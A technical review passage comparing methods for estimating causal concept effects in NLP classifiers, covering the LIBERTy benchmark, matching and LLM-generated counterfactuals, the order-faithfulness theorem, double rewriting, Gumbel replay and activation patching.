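
GPT-4o would then write a second statement from the new values, using the same persona and template. The man has a better degree, more experience and a certificate, so the model being explained will probably rate him higher even if it ignores gender itself. With education noise of 0.1 instead of 0.4, both versions of the applicant would have a bachelor's degree, and the two statements would describe the same career.

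Random decoding would break the first step. At a higher temperature, GPT-4o chooses each word partly by chance, which adds background factors that nobody recorded. The second statement could then differ from the first because the random draws were different. Toker and colleagues found that random decoding often produced an entirely new story, even when only one concept value had changed. One alternative is to average over many texts, and another is to reuse the same random draws. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reuses them for language models that control other systems, by inferring the draws behind an episode and replaying them with a changed prompt.

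Temperature zero makes the counterfactual reproducible, but it doesn't ensure that only the concept changes. In one example from Toker and colleagues, the socioeconomic status of a digital marketer rises from low to medium and her other listed concepts stay the same. But only the medium-status statement mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which a recruiter would count in her favour. The reference effect of socioeconomic status for this applicant therefore includes the explained model's response to leadership experience that GPT-4o added.

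### Three datasets and their readers

The other two datasets are about workplace violence and disease. The causal graph for workplace violence is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the disease dataset, the label is the disease, which causes the patient's symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the label.

| | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
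| Text | Interview with a nurse | Post asking for medical advice | Personal statement |
| Label | No, verbal or physical violence | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Three levels of quality |
| Other concepts | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Average length in words | 351 | 311 | 313 |
| Test pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |
| Concept values that readers found | 97.9% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plausibility of the counterfactual, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.07 |

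The last two rows come from 13 people who checked a sample of the texts. They marked concept values that a text neither stated nor implied, and judged whether the same person could have written both texts of a pair in parallel worlds. They also gave the texts average scores of at least 4.77 out of 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency.

CV screening has the weakest results. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive concepts when it writes. If a statement omits the applicant's race, changing race can affect the explained model only through education or accidental wording. When GPT-4o does include a sensitive concept, it can produce sentences that few real applicants would write, such as "My medium socioeconomic background has instilled in me a strong work ethic." Such explicit statements also make concepts easy to detect. Classifiers trained on 500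 texts per dataset recovered the concept values with 90 to 96% accuracy, which helps the methods that match on predicted concepts.

### Matching comes out ahead

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on LIBERTy texts, and only prompted GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. One of the explained models, GPT-4o, also wrote the texts.

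Five of the eight explanation methods are kinds of matching, and each averages over three matches. Approx matches texts on predicted concept labels, while ConVecs, a new method, compares the predicted probabilities of all the concepts. The other three compare text vectors, each from a different encoder: an ordinary sentence encoder, an untuned DeBERTa, and a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label. The sixth method generates counterfactuals by having Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the original text. The last two are LEACE and ConceptSHAP, though ConceptSHAP is used only to rank concepts over a whole dataset. The error below is the mean of the three distances used on CEBaB.

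| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error: violence | Error: disease | Error: CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Matching, untuned encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
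| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.65 | – |

LEACE's average covers only the three trained models on the disease data. On the same models and data, generated counterfactuals had an average error of 0.59 and the fine-tuned encoder 0.29. LEACE therefore had a higher error than both, but its gap with generated counterfactuals is smaller than the table suggests.

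Approx and ConVecs are at a disadvantage here because they estimate direct effects, while the reference effects are total effects. For the applicant in the example, Approx would look for a man with a bachelor's degree, although the counterfactual man has a master's.

The fine-tuned encoder's success is surprising. Toker and colleagues attribute it to representations that suit the task, and write that their matching results agree with those of Gat and colleagues. But on CEBaB, an encoder fine-tuned to predict the label did no better than a random match, probably because it tended to pick texts with the same label as the original. That would make the estimated effects too small, which can't have happened on LIBERTy. With DeBERTa as the explained model, the method's error on the violence data was 0.11, while a method that always predicted no change would have scored roughly 0.3 or more, judging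 by how strongly DeBERTa responds to the concepts. The encoder's representations must have captured the separate concepts as well as the label, and it is unclear why this worked so much better than on CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the encoder's similarity to the model being explained. For DeBERTa, the encoder was the same kind of network trained for the same task, and the method's average error was 0.16, compared with 0.27 for T5, 0.39 for Qwen-2.5, 0.41 for Llama-3.1 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Errors for a large commercial model will probably be closer to the GPT-4o figure.

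The global scores, which compare rankings of concepts by overall importance, show a similar pattern. Averaged over the three datasets, the fine-tuned encoder put 84% of concept pairs in the right order, ConVecs 82%, Approx 77%, generated counterfactuals 62% and ConceptSHAP 41%, no better than chance. For GPT-4o on the CV data, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The fine-tuned encoder and generated counterfactuals both identified work experience and education, but in place of race the encoder selected age and the generated counterfactuals selected socioeconomic status.

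### Why rewriting leads on one test and trails on the other

Generation's error is about 0.3 on CEBaB and 0.55 on LIBERTy. Approx with several matches has similar errors on both, at 0.49 and 0.45, so generation has the lower error on CEBaB but the higher one on LIBERTy. This reversal seems to come mostly from generation doing worse on LIBERTy, although the scales aren't quite comparable because the tests differ in the models being explained and the number of classes.

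Toker and colleagues blame the human edits in CEBaB. People and language models both change a text as little as possible, so a language model's rewrite resembles the crowdworker's, particularly when the texts are short and simple. In their view, a test based on human edits measures how well a method imitates human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. LIBERTy's counterfactuals come from the data-generating process, so a minimal edit is not especially likely to match them.

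T5's success after training on crowdworkers' edits gives this argument some support, but its conclusion is too strong. ChatGPT did nearly as well without seeing any of the edits, and if the human edits are reasonable counterfactuals, agreeing with them is evidence of accuracy.

Other research does support the idea that language models are poor at counterfactual editing. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues collected 2,377 short scenarios with requests to rewrite them as if one event had been different. In one, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he plays classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened had he played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the correlation and made the sky clear in its rewrite, although music doesn't affect the weather. Leading models, all newer than the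 Gemini 1.5 Pro that rewrote the LIBERTy texts, produced valid edits for only 54% of the requests on average.

In LIBERTy, though, common sense isn't enough to find the right answer. Gemini received the names of the concepts and, in some prompts, their causal roles, but never the equations or the noise. Nothing in the applicant's statement shows that this person would have had a master's degree if they were a man. An editor who changed only the gender would get the total effect wrong but might get the direct effect exactly right. Matching methods learn from 500 texts that the same equations produced, so they can pick up some of the invented relationships.

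This ignorance of the mechanism can't explain the whole reversal, because generation did worst on the disease dataset, which has the simplest mechanism. In the disease graph, the only symptoms that affect another are light sensitivity and nasal congestion, which both influence headache, so changing dizziness, fever, weakness, facial pain or headache should leave the other symptoms unchanged. Yet generation's error was 0.67 on this dataset, compared with 0.52 on the CV data, where gender, race and age affect almost everything.

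A better explanation for the disease results may be that GPT-4o rewrites the whole post while Gemini edits a few phrases. To remove a psychiatric technician's slight weakness in one printed pair, GPT-4o dropped the sentence about fatigue, but it also added a passage about the fulfilment she finds in her work and another about struggling to keep up with the "youthful energy" of her niece and nephew, which still hints at weakness. If these changes shift the explained model's output slightly, the shift becomes part of the reference effect, and a careful edit that leaves the output unchanged gets no credit. Generation's order-faithfulness on the disease data is 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This fits the explanation, since many unchanged outputs would produce many ties.

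Matching also benefits from how LIBERTy was built. GPT-4o wrote both the candidate texts and the test texts, using the same equations and the same kinds of personas and templates. Toker and colleagues see this as a reason matching is more reliable. The advantage is partly fair, because a company explaining its own screening model could also search past applications from the same population. But real applications vary in ways that the graph and GPT-4o's style don't capture, so good matches would be harder to find. Each test therefore favours methods whose stand-in texts come from the same source as its references, whether crowdworkers or GPT-4o.

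The reversal is also less general than it appears from the averages. For GPT-4o, the largest model explained, generation's higher average error comes from the disease posts. On the violence and CV data together, generation and the fine-tuned encoder had nearly equal errors, at about 0.48 each. On the CV data alone, generation had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the encoder, though the encoder did better on order-faithfulness (0.65 against 0.60).

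### The prompt that did best

Toker and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt would help Gemini. They compared four prompts on the CV data, using the three trained models.

| Prompt | Concepts mentioned besides the one to change | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | None | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | All, without their causal roles | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | Confounders, which must not change | 0.55 | 0.55 |
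| Mediators and Confounders | Confounders, which must not change, and mediators, which may | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In their results, Fix All has the lowest error and the highest order-faithfulness, and Mediators and Confounders ranks third on both measures. They nevertheless write that Mediators and Confounders performed best, and they used it in all their other experiments.

Toker and colleagues describe Fix All as an instruction to hold all other concepts constant, but the prompt they print only lists the concepts and notes that some may need adjusting. If they ran that prompt, Gemini had to work out the causal roles itself, and it did slightly better than when it was given them. The Fix All result therefore doesn't show that rewriting works best when everything else stays fixed. The choice of prompt hardly affects the comparison with matching, since an improvement of 0.03 would still leave generation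 behind the fine-tuned encoder and Approx.

A more informative experiment would be to give Gemini the recomputed concept values, such as the master's degree and the extra years of experience, and ask it to edit the text accordingly. If the error fell sharply, that would show that generation had failed because Gemini lacked the mechanism. If the error stayed high, the cause would have to be the way Gemini writes or the accidental changes in GPT-4o's texts. One could also score all the methods against direct effects by changing gender in the list of concepts without recomputing education.

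### How much GPT-4o responds to race, gender and age

Since the equations are known, LIBERTy also shows how strongly each concept affects the true label, which can be compared with a model's sensitivity to that concept. Each score in the table is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (no change) to 2.

| Concept | Three trained models | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect on the true label |
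|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.35–0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 0.74–1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 0.51–1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| CV: race | 0.52–0.74 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CV: gender | 0.36–0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CV: age | 0.50–0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

In the version published in July 2026, Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary language models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to be. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested, and it scores below the trained models on five of the six rows. On the sixth, race in the violence data, its sensitivity is the highest of all five models and well above the effect on the label.

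Deliberate training is also a doubtful explanation for GPT-4o's weak response to gender. GPT-4o never saw the invented equations, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce their effects. On the CV data it responded just as weakly to certificates (0.23), socioeconomic status (0.24) and volunteering (0.25), which developers have less reason to suppress. Because the scores measure total effects, its response to gender may also come partly or wholly from differences in education. Testing the explanation would require a version of the model from before that training.

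Some of the sensitivity may be a response to new wording rather than to the concepts. On the violence data, Llama-3.1's scores for all seven concepts lie between 0.21 and 0.23, although the concepts' effects on the label range from 0.48 to 1.27. A model responding to the content of the interviews would be unlikely to have such similar scores for gender, seniority and type of licence.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this kind of reaction. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this comparison to an earlier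 study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The comparison can still detect real effects, since it confirmed a gender bias in how models infer people's occupations from biographies. LIBERTy has no such baseline, but one would be easy to add by having GPT-4o reword each text without changing any of its concepts.

### Reuse and related tests on images

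Other researchers have begun to use the data. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) tests its method on the disease posts, as well as on film reviews and a dataset derived from Reddit.

Image researchers have similar tools but have mostly used them to evaluate the counterfactuals themselves. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* compares three families of image generators built on structural causal models. It measures whether the intended change appears, whether the rest of the image stays the same and whether the result looks realistic. Accidental changes are a problem for images too. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a generator that learned age as either young or old. When it changes another attribute of someone who is nearly old, it may also age the person slightly, and the explanation will then wrongly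 attribute the effect of age on the prediction to the other attribute.

Researchers can also check whether synthetic data leads to the same explanation as real data. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) proposes computing a concept's importance from generated images and from photographs, then taking the difference between the two scores. The equivalent for LIBERTy would be to also rank the explanation methods on real personal statements, but no one knows the structural counterfactuals of real applicants.

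## How errors in the counterfactuals distort explanations and their scores

Outside LIBERTy, a crowdworker, a language model or a search procedure has to guess the counterfactual, and the explained model also responds to any errors in the guess. As with matching, averaging removes errors that vary randomly from text to text, but not errors that shift the estimate in the same direction every time. The theoretical case for counterfactual explanations depends on which kind of error dominates.

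### The order-faithfulness theorem

Formally, a method is order-faithful if its average result over possible datasets ranks concept changes in the same order as the CaCE. Gat and colleagues prove two results for models that output a single number. Explanations from approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of changes. For any method they call non-causal, one can slightly modify the process and choose a model so that the method ranks some pair of changes wrongly.

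The first part follows from their definition of an approximate counterfactual. Write *x*<sub>c′</sub> for the true counterfactual of a text and *x̃*<sub>c′</sub> for its approximation. By definition,

*f*(*x̃*<sub>c′</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>c′</sub>) + ε, with E[ε] = 0,

unless the text already has the value *c*′, in which case the approximation is the text itself. The method averages *f*(*x̃*<sub>c′</sub>) − *f*(*x̃*<sub>c</sub>) over the dataset. Since the errors average zero, the expected result is

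E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)],

which is the CaCE. If the expected estimate equals the true effect for every change, the expected ranking is correct too.

In the second part, a non-causal method uses only the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the one concept under study. The proof constructs two models that are indistinguishable in such data but in which the concepts' effects rank differently. Suppose that in the first model, good food raises the probability of "positive" by 0.30 and good ambiance raises it by 0.25. Suppose also that a hidden factor, such as whether the restaurant has a trained chef, completely determines the quality of the food. The second model gives the same output as the first, plus 0.10 if the food is bad and minus 0.10 if there is no trained chef. In ordinary reviews, the food is bad exactly when there is no trained chef, so the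 two terms cancel and the two models give the same output for every review.

An intervention distinguishes the two models. Improving the food without hiring a chef removes the 0.10 bonus but keeps the 0.10 penalty, so it raises the new model's output by only 0.20, less than the 0.25 for ambiance. The non-causal method gets the same data for both models, so it returns the same ranking, which must be wrong for one of them.

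In general, the added terms lower the larger effect by 2*d*, where *d* is the gap between the two effects, so it ends up *d* below the smaller one. In the printed proof, these terms have the opposite signs and would raise the larger effect by 2*d*, but swapping the signs repairs the proof.

### What the proof assumes

The first part of the theorem assumes that an editor's errors average zero, but whether this holds for real editors is an open question. Some errors plausibly do average zero. For example, the explained model may have learned that long reviews tend to be negative, but if one matched review is longer than the original and the next is shorter, the resulting errors may cancel. Gat and colleagues explain that differences in length and style do not bias the CaCE in a large dataset if they are unrelated to the concepts, though they can distort it in a small one. There is no similar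 reason to expect errors to cancel when an editor changes two concepts at once.

Two changes can be ranked correctly even if the errors in their estimated effects don't average zero. If the average errors are *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, the expected ranking is right whenever |*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>| is smaller than the gap between the true effects. Counterfactuals of moderate quality can therefore reliably rank food above noise but still misorder two concepts with similar effects.

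The second part covers few of the methods in use. Among the concept-based methods that Abraham and colleagues compared, only CONEXP clearly fits the definition. S-Learner and Approx also use the labels of other concepts, and TCAV and INLP use the network's internals. Feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which the comparison did not include, also fall outside the definition because they run the model on altered inputs. The theorem does not show that any of these methods would rank effects wrongly.

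However, the construction in the proof goes beyond the theorem and shows that matching can fail. Nobody labelled the chef, so a method that adjusts for every labelled concept still gets identical data for both models. Matching can't distinguish the models either, because no ordinary review combines good food with an untrained chef. Its estimate for the new model is always 0.10 too high, so matches do not qualify as approximate counterfactuals in this case. Only running the model on a new input, with better food and the same chef, would reveal the difference.

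The example is somewhat artificial because the new model takes the hidden factor directly as input, while a real classifier receives only the text. Gat and colleagues call this a simplification and suggest that the hidden factor could instead modify the text before the model receives it. A more realistic example would be a classifier that relies on a turn of phrase that always accompanies bad food in the data.

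### A bias that averaging does not remove

In the original model, the true effects are 0.30 for food and 0.25 for ambiance. Suppose that editors who improve the ambiance also make the food sound better, which adds 0.10 to the output. The estimated effect of ambiance is then 0.35, so ambiance wrongly ranks above food.

Suppose also that each edit adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows how often the estimates rank food first, by the number of edits averaged for each concept.

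| Edits averaged | Random errors only | Random errors and the extra 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

More edits make the correct ranking nearly certain when the errors are all random, but they make the wrong ranking nearly certain when the shared error is present. Gat and colleagues recommend generating several counterfactuals partly because a single one might give a biased estimate, but averaging reduces only the variance, not the bias.

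The ranking would still be correct if edits to food and edits to ambiance inflated the estimates equally. If editors who improve the food also add 0.10 by making the ambiance sound better, the estimates are 0.40 for food and 0.35 for ambiance. Both are too high, but food still comes first.

### How the errors change the scores

The reference effects in a test set contain errors as well. Let *r* be the true effect, *r* + η the effect measured on the test pair, and *e* the estimate of an explanation method. If the noise η averages zero and is independent of the estimate, then

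E‖*r* + η − *e*‖² = E‖*r* − *e*‖² + E‖η‖²,

because the cross term 2(*r* − *e*) · η averages zero. The expected squared error is the true squared error plus the variance of the noise. A perfect explanation, with *e* = *r*, therefore scores E‖η‖² instead of zero. If the noise has a typical length of 0.4 and a method's own error is 0.3, the square root of its expected score is 0.5, and a perfect explanation gets 0.4. Most of the measured error would then belong to the test set.

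Averaging squared errors keeps methods in the right order, since the noise adds the same amount to each method's score. CEBaB's L2 score averages distances without squaring them, so noise can change the order. Suppose the noise always has length 0.4 and is at right angles to a method's error. A method that is off by 0.3 on every text scores 0.5. Another method is exactly right on half of the texts and off by 0.56 on the rest, so its average true error is lower, at 0.28. But it scores 0.40 on the first half and 0.69 on the second, for a worse average of 0.54.

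Noise also makes reference effects larger than the true effects. For example, adding noise of length 0.4 at right angles to a true effect of length 0.3 gives a reference effect of length 0.5. The norm difference, where lower is better, is then 0.2 for a perfect explanation and zero for one that exaggerates the effect by two thirds.

One can measure the noise with CEBaB's double edits. The model's outputs on two independent edits of the same text differ by η<sub>1</sub> − η<sub>2</sub>, whose expected squared length is 2E‖η‖². Half of the average squared difference therefore estimates the noise variance, which one can subtract from every method's squared error. However, if both editors make the same error, such as making the food sound better, it cancels in the difference and the estimate misses it.

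Shared errors are worse for the scores than noise. Suppose the editors' errors average *b* instead of zero, so that the reference for ambiance is 0.35 instead of 0.25. A perfect explanation is then off by 0.10, while a method that reproduces the editors' bias appears to have no error. More generally, a method whose estimate contains λ times the editors' bias gets a squared error of (1 − λ)²‖*b*‖², on top of the noise. This is lower than a perfect explanation's error for any λ between 0 and 2, so even a method that exaggerates the bias by half would score better. Such biases may partly explain why generated counterfactuals did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy.

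### Rewriting twice

Some unwanted changes are predictable enough to cancel. For example, GPT-4o usually corrects typos when it rewrites a text, even if the prompt forbids other changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average effect of an attribute, such as length, on the scores from a reward model, which rates a language model's responses and helps to train it. To cancel the unwanted changes, the method compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, instead of with the original.

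Write *R* for the reward and Re(*y*, *w*) for a rewrite of the response *y* in which the attribute has the value *w*, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For a response that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)),

and for a response that lacks it,

*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

One film review in the data starts with a vowel, is full of typos, and has a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

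Reber and colleagues prove that these estimates are correct on average if the unwanted changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute, and if their contribution to the reward simply adds to that of the other attributes. Their expected contribution is then the same on both sides of the subtraction, so it cancels.

One test of the double-rewrite method added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that start with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference between group averages became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Another test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be small, as long reviews were made increasingly likely to be positive. The difference between group averages changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimates were near zero but drifted downwards,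 and the double-rewrite estimates were stable.

For the reward models tested, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than comparing group averages did. This suggests that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

Whether double rewriting would restore the correct ranking of food and ambiance depends on how the editor tends to change the text. The table gives the estimated effect of ambiance; the true effect is 0.25.

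| Habit | Review with bad ambiance | Review with good ambiance |
|---|---|---|
| The first rewrite of any kind makes the food sound better, and later ones keep it that way | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only improving the ambiance makes the food sound better, and later rewrites keep it that way | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Improving the ambiance makes the food sound better, and worsening it makes the food sound worse | 0.35 | 0.35 |

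Correcting typos resembles the habit in the top row, where the error cancels completely. The bottom row's habit violates the assumption about direction, so double rewriting cancels none of the error. This second habit seems likely for reviews, because an editor who turns "hated" into "loved" would probably turn it back when asked for the opposite change.

Reber and colleagues also use double rewrites as a check. If a rewriter changed only the attribute, undoing the change should restore the original distribution of rewards. In their data the distribution shifted, which showed that the rewriter had changed other things too. But a rewriter that praises the food in the first rewrite and criticises it in the second would pass this check.

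The additivity assumption is also doubtful for classifiers. If a review already has a 95% probability of being positive, praise for the food can add at most five percentage points, whereas it might add twenty to a mixed review. The unwanted change then contributes different amounts to the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that every application meets them.

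### Replaying the random draws

When a language model writes both the original and the counterfactual, some of the differences between them are due to chance. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally draws each one at random. LIBERTy avoids this by always taking the most probable token. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep the randomness and reuse it. They choose each token by the rule

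token = the *t* with the largest value of log *p*<sub>t</sub> + *u*<sub>t</sub>,

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the token's probability and the *u*<sub>t</sub> are independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. This rule selects every token with exactly the probability *p*<sub>t</sub>. Since all the chance is now in the numbers *u*<sub>t</sub>, one can change the prompt and run the model again with the same numbers.

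Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the log of its token's probability gives −0.31 for A and −0.42 for B, so the model writes A, which has the higher total. If a changed prompt moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the totals become −0.16 and −0.70, and the model writes A again. The same would happen with any random numbers that originally led to A. A changed prompt can replace one token with another only if it makes the second more probable relative to the first, a property called counterfactual stability. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, a common practice, can break this property.

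In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model generates the statement that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If one changes "blue" to "purple" and regenerates the rest with the same random draws, the reference to the sea becomes a reference to lavender. With fresh draws, the model instead generates a thank-you to the user for asking.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator while the model writes, which takes little memory. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, work with existing texts whose generator state wasn't saved. They sample random numbers that would have made the model write the observed text, then reuse them after modifying the model. They found that common ways of modifying a language model have side effects, such as interventions aimed at gender also changing unrelated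 completions.

A replayed text is the true counterfactual only if the sampling rule is right, and the token probabilities don't determine which rule is right. Suppose a new prompt changes the probabilities of A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Gumbel rule, one third of the cases that produced A now produce B. Under another possible rule with the same probabilities, all of them do. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel rule as simple and long used in models of human choice. The choice of rule is harmless when researchers create a new test set, because they can build the rule into the generator. It becomes a real assumption when the language model stands in for a human writer, as in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the technique to student writing.

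Replaying also favours the original wording because, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, it always raises the probability of the observed token. In the example above, A would have a probability of 0.4 with fresh draws but two thirds with replayed ones. Similar wording is useful for reducing noise, but it is not evidence that the writer would have kept those words. The random numbers are also tied to positions in the text, so if the counterfactual sentence is one token longer, they no longer line up with the same content.

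The technique therefore removes random differences but leaves systematic ones. If GPT-4o adds leadership experience to job applicants' profiles whenever their socioeconomic status rises, it will probably still do so when the same random draws are reused.

### Filtering edits with concept classifiers

A more direct remedy is to discard edits that changed the wrong thing. Gat and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept, removed any ChatGPT counterfactual in which a concept that should have stayed fixed appeared to change, and trained their matching encoder on the rest. With the usual candidates, filtering made almost no difference: the L2 error was 0.65 with it and 0.66 without. After they added faulty counterfactuals to the candidates, the errors were 0.70 with filtering and 0.77 without. Filtering thus taught the encoder to avoid faulty edits, which helps only when the candidates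 include some. They did not test how much filtering improves counterfactuals that serve directly as explanations or references.

A calculation suggests that filtering can help when faulty edits change the food label. Suppose half of the ambiance edits also turn bad food into good food, which adds 0.20 each time, and the other half are clean. The average bias is 0.10. If the classifier catches 80% of the faulty edits, one in six of the remaining edits is faulty, and the bias falls to 0.03. The estimate for ambiance is then 0.28, and food correctly ranks first. But if every edit makes good food sound slightly better, the label stays "good" and the filter removes nothing. Filtering may also leave an unrepresentative set of texts, because aspects are easier to separate in a review that lists them one by one than in one that expresses a single overall mood.

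### The causal graph decides what counts as an error

All these remedies require deciding which changes are unwanted, and that decision comes from a causal graph, which shows which concepts influence which but doesn't give the exact equations. Gat and colleagues treat access to such a graph as the first requirement of any causal estimate. The effect must also be identifiable from the graph. For CEBaB, they assume that the four aspects of a meal (food, service, ambiance and noise) don't affect one another. To estimate the effect of service, one then holds the other three fixed but lets the reader's star rating change, because it depends on all four.

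Holding the rating fixed when matching reviews would be a serious mistake. Suppose readers and the explained model both add one star for good service and one for good food. A review with bad service and good food then has the same rating as one with good service and bad food. Matching these two reviews gives an estimated effect of zero for service, although the true effect is one star.

The graph also determines whether the editors in the ambiance example made a mistake. If a pleasant room makes diners enjoy their food more, a counterfactual that improves the ambiance should also improve the food. The direct effect of ambiance would still be 0.25, but its total effect could be 0.35, which would rightly rank it above food. Edits that left the food unchanged would always underestimate this total effect, and a filter that rejected edits that changed the food would discard the accurate ones.

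Ordinary reviews do not reveal which graph is correct. Gat and colleagues expect domain experts to supply the graph and consider this worth the effort in fields such as medicine. In most of their experiments, Toker and colleagues gave the correct confounders and mediators to the language model that wrote the counterfactuals. Their scores therefore don't include the errors people would make by drawing the wrong graph for real applicants or patients. Someone unsure whether ambiance affects food can estimate ambiance's effect under both graphs. In this example the estimates are 0.25 and 0.35, so the data alone would not justify ranking ambiance above or below food.

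## Interventions inside the network: what they estimate and how certain the result is

The reference effects discussed so far come from changing the text. One can also keep the text and overwrite part of the network's computation. In activation patching, one runs the model on two inputs, saves a component's activation from one run, and inserts it into the other. The component may be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words), or a whole layer. The resulting change in the output is a causal effect, but usually a different one from the ICaCE.

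### Effects that pass through one component

Let *x* be the review with the rude waiter and *x̃* the version with the friendly one. Write *M*(*x*) for the component's activation on *x*, and *Y*(*x*, *m*) for the output when the model reads *x* with that component set to *m*. Then

total effect = *Y*(*x̃*, *M*(*x̃*)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*)),

natural direct effect = *Y*(*x̃*, *M*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*)),

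natural indirect effect = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x̃*)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*)).

The total effect is the empirical ICaCE. Patching measures the indirect effect, which is the part of the total effect that passes through the chosen component. The mediator here is a piece of the network, whereas the mediators in earlier sections were other concepts, such as food going cold because of slow service.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text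 but set the neuron to its activation for "man". They patched attention heads similarly on sentences about pairs of occupations, and found that 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of patching all of them.

Indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. The two small models used earlier to compare attribution methods can illustrate this, with components A and B replacing the input features and better service switching both components from 0 to 1.

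| Experiment | A·B | min(1, A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole text with the friendly version | 1 | 1 |
| Rude version, with A copied from the friendly one | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly version, with A copied from the rude one | −1 | 0 |

In the first network, copying A into the rude version doesn't change the output, although the output depends on A. In the second, copying A produces the full effect, but so would copying B, and removing A from the friendly version changes nothing. An engineer who runs only one of these experiments can miss a component that matters or overrate one that has a backup. For the attention heads they studied, Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects summed to within about 11% of the joint effect, but this is not a general rule.

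Patching also inherits any errors in the counterfactual text, such as unintended praise for the food.

### A cheaper approximation and when it fails

Exact patching requires separate runs for every component and every pair of texts, which is too slow for large networks with many thousands of connections. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient. If *a* is the component's activation on the original text, *ã* its activation on the counterfactual, and *L* the output as a function of that activation, then

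*L*(*ã*) − *L*(*a*) ≈ (*ã* − *a*) · ∇*L*(*a*).

The number of runs per pair no longer depends on the number of components. Some papers reverse the sign because they put the original activation into a run on the counterfactual text and measure how far the output moves back toward the original.

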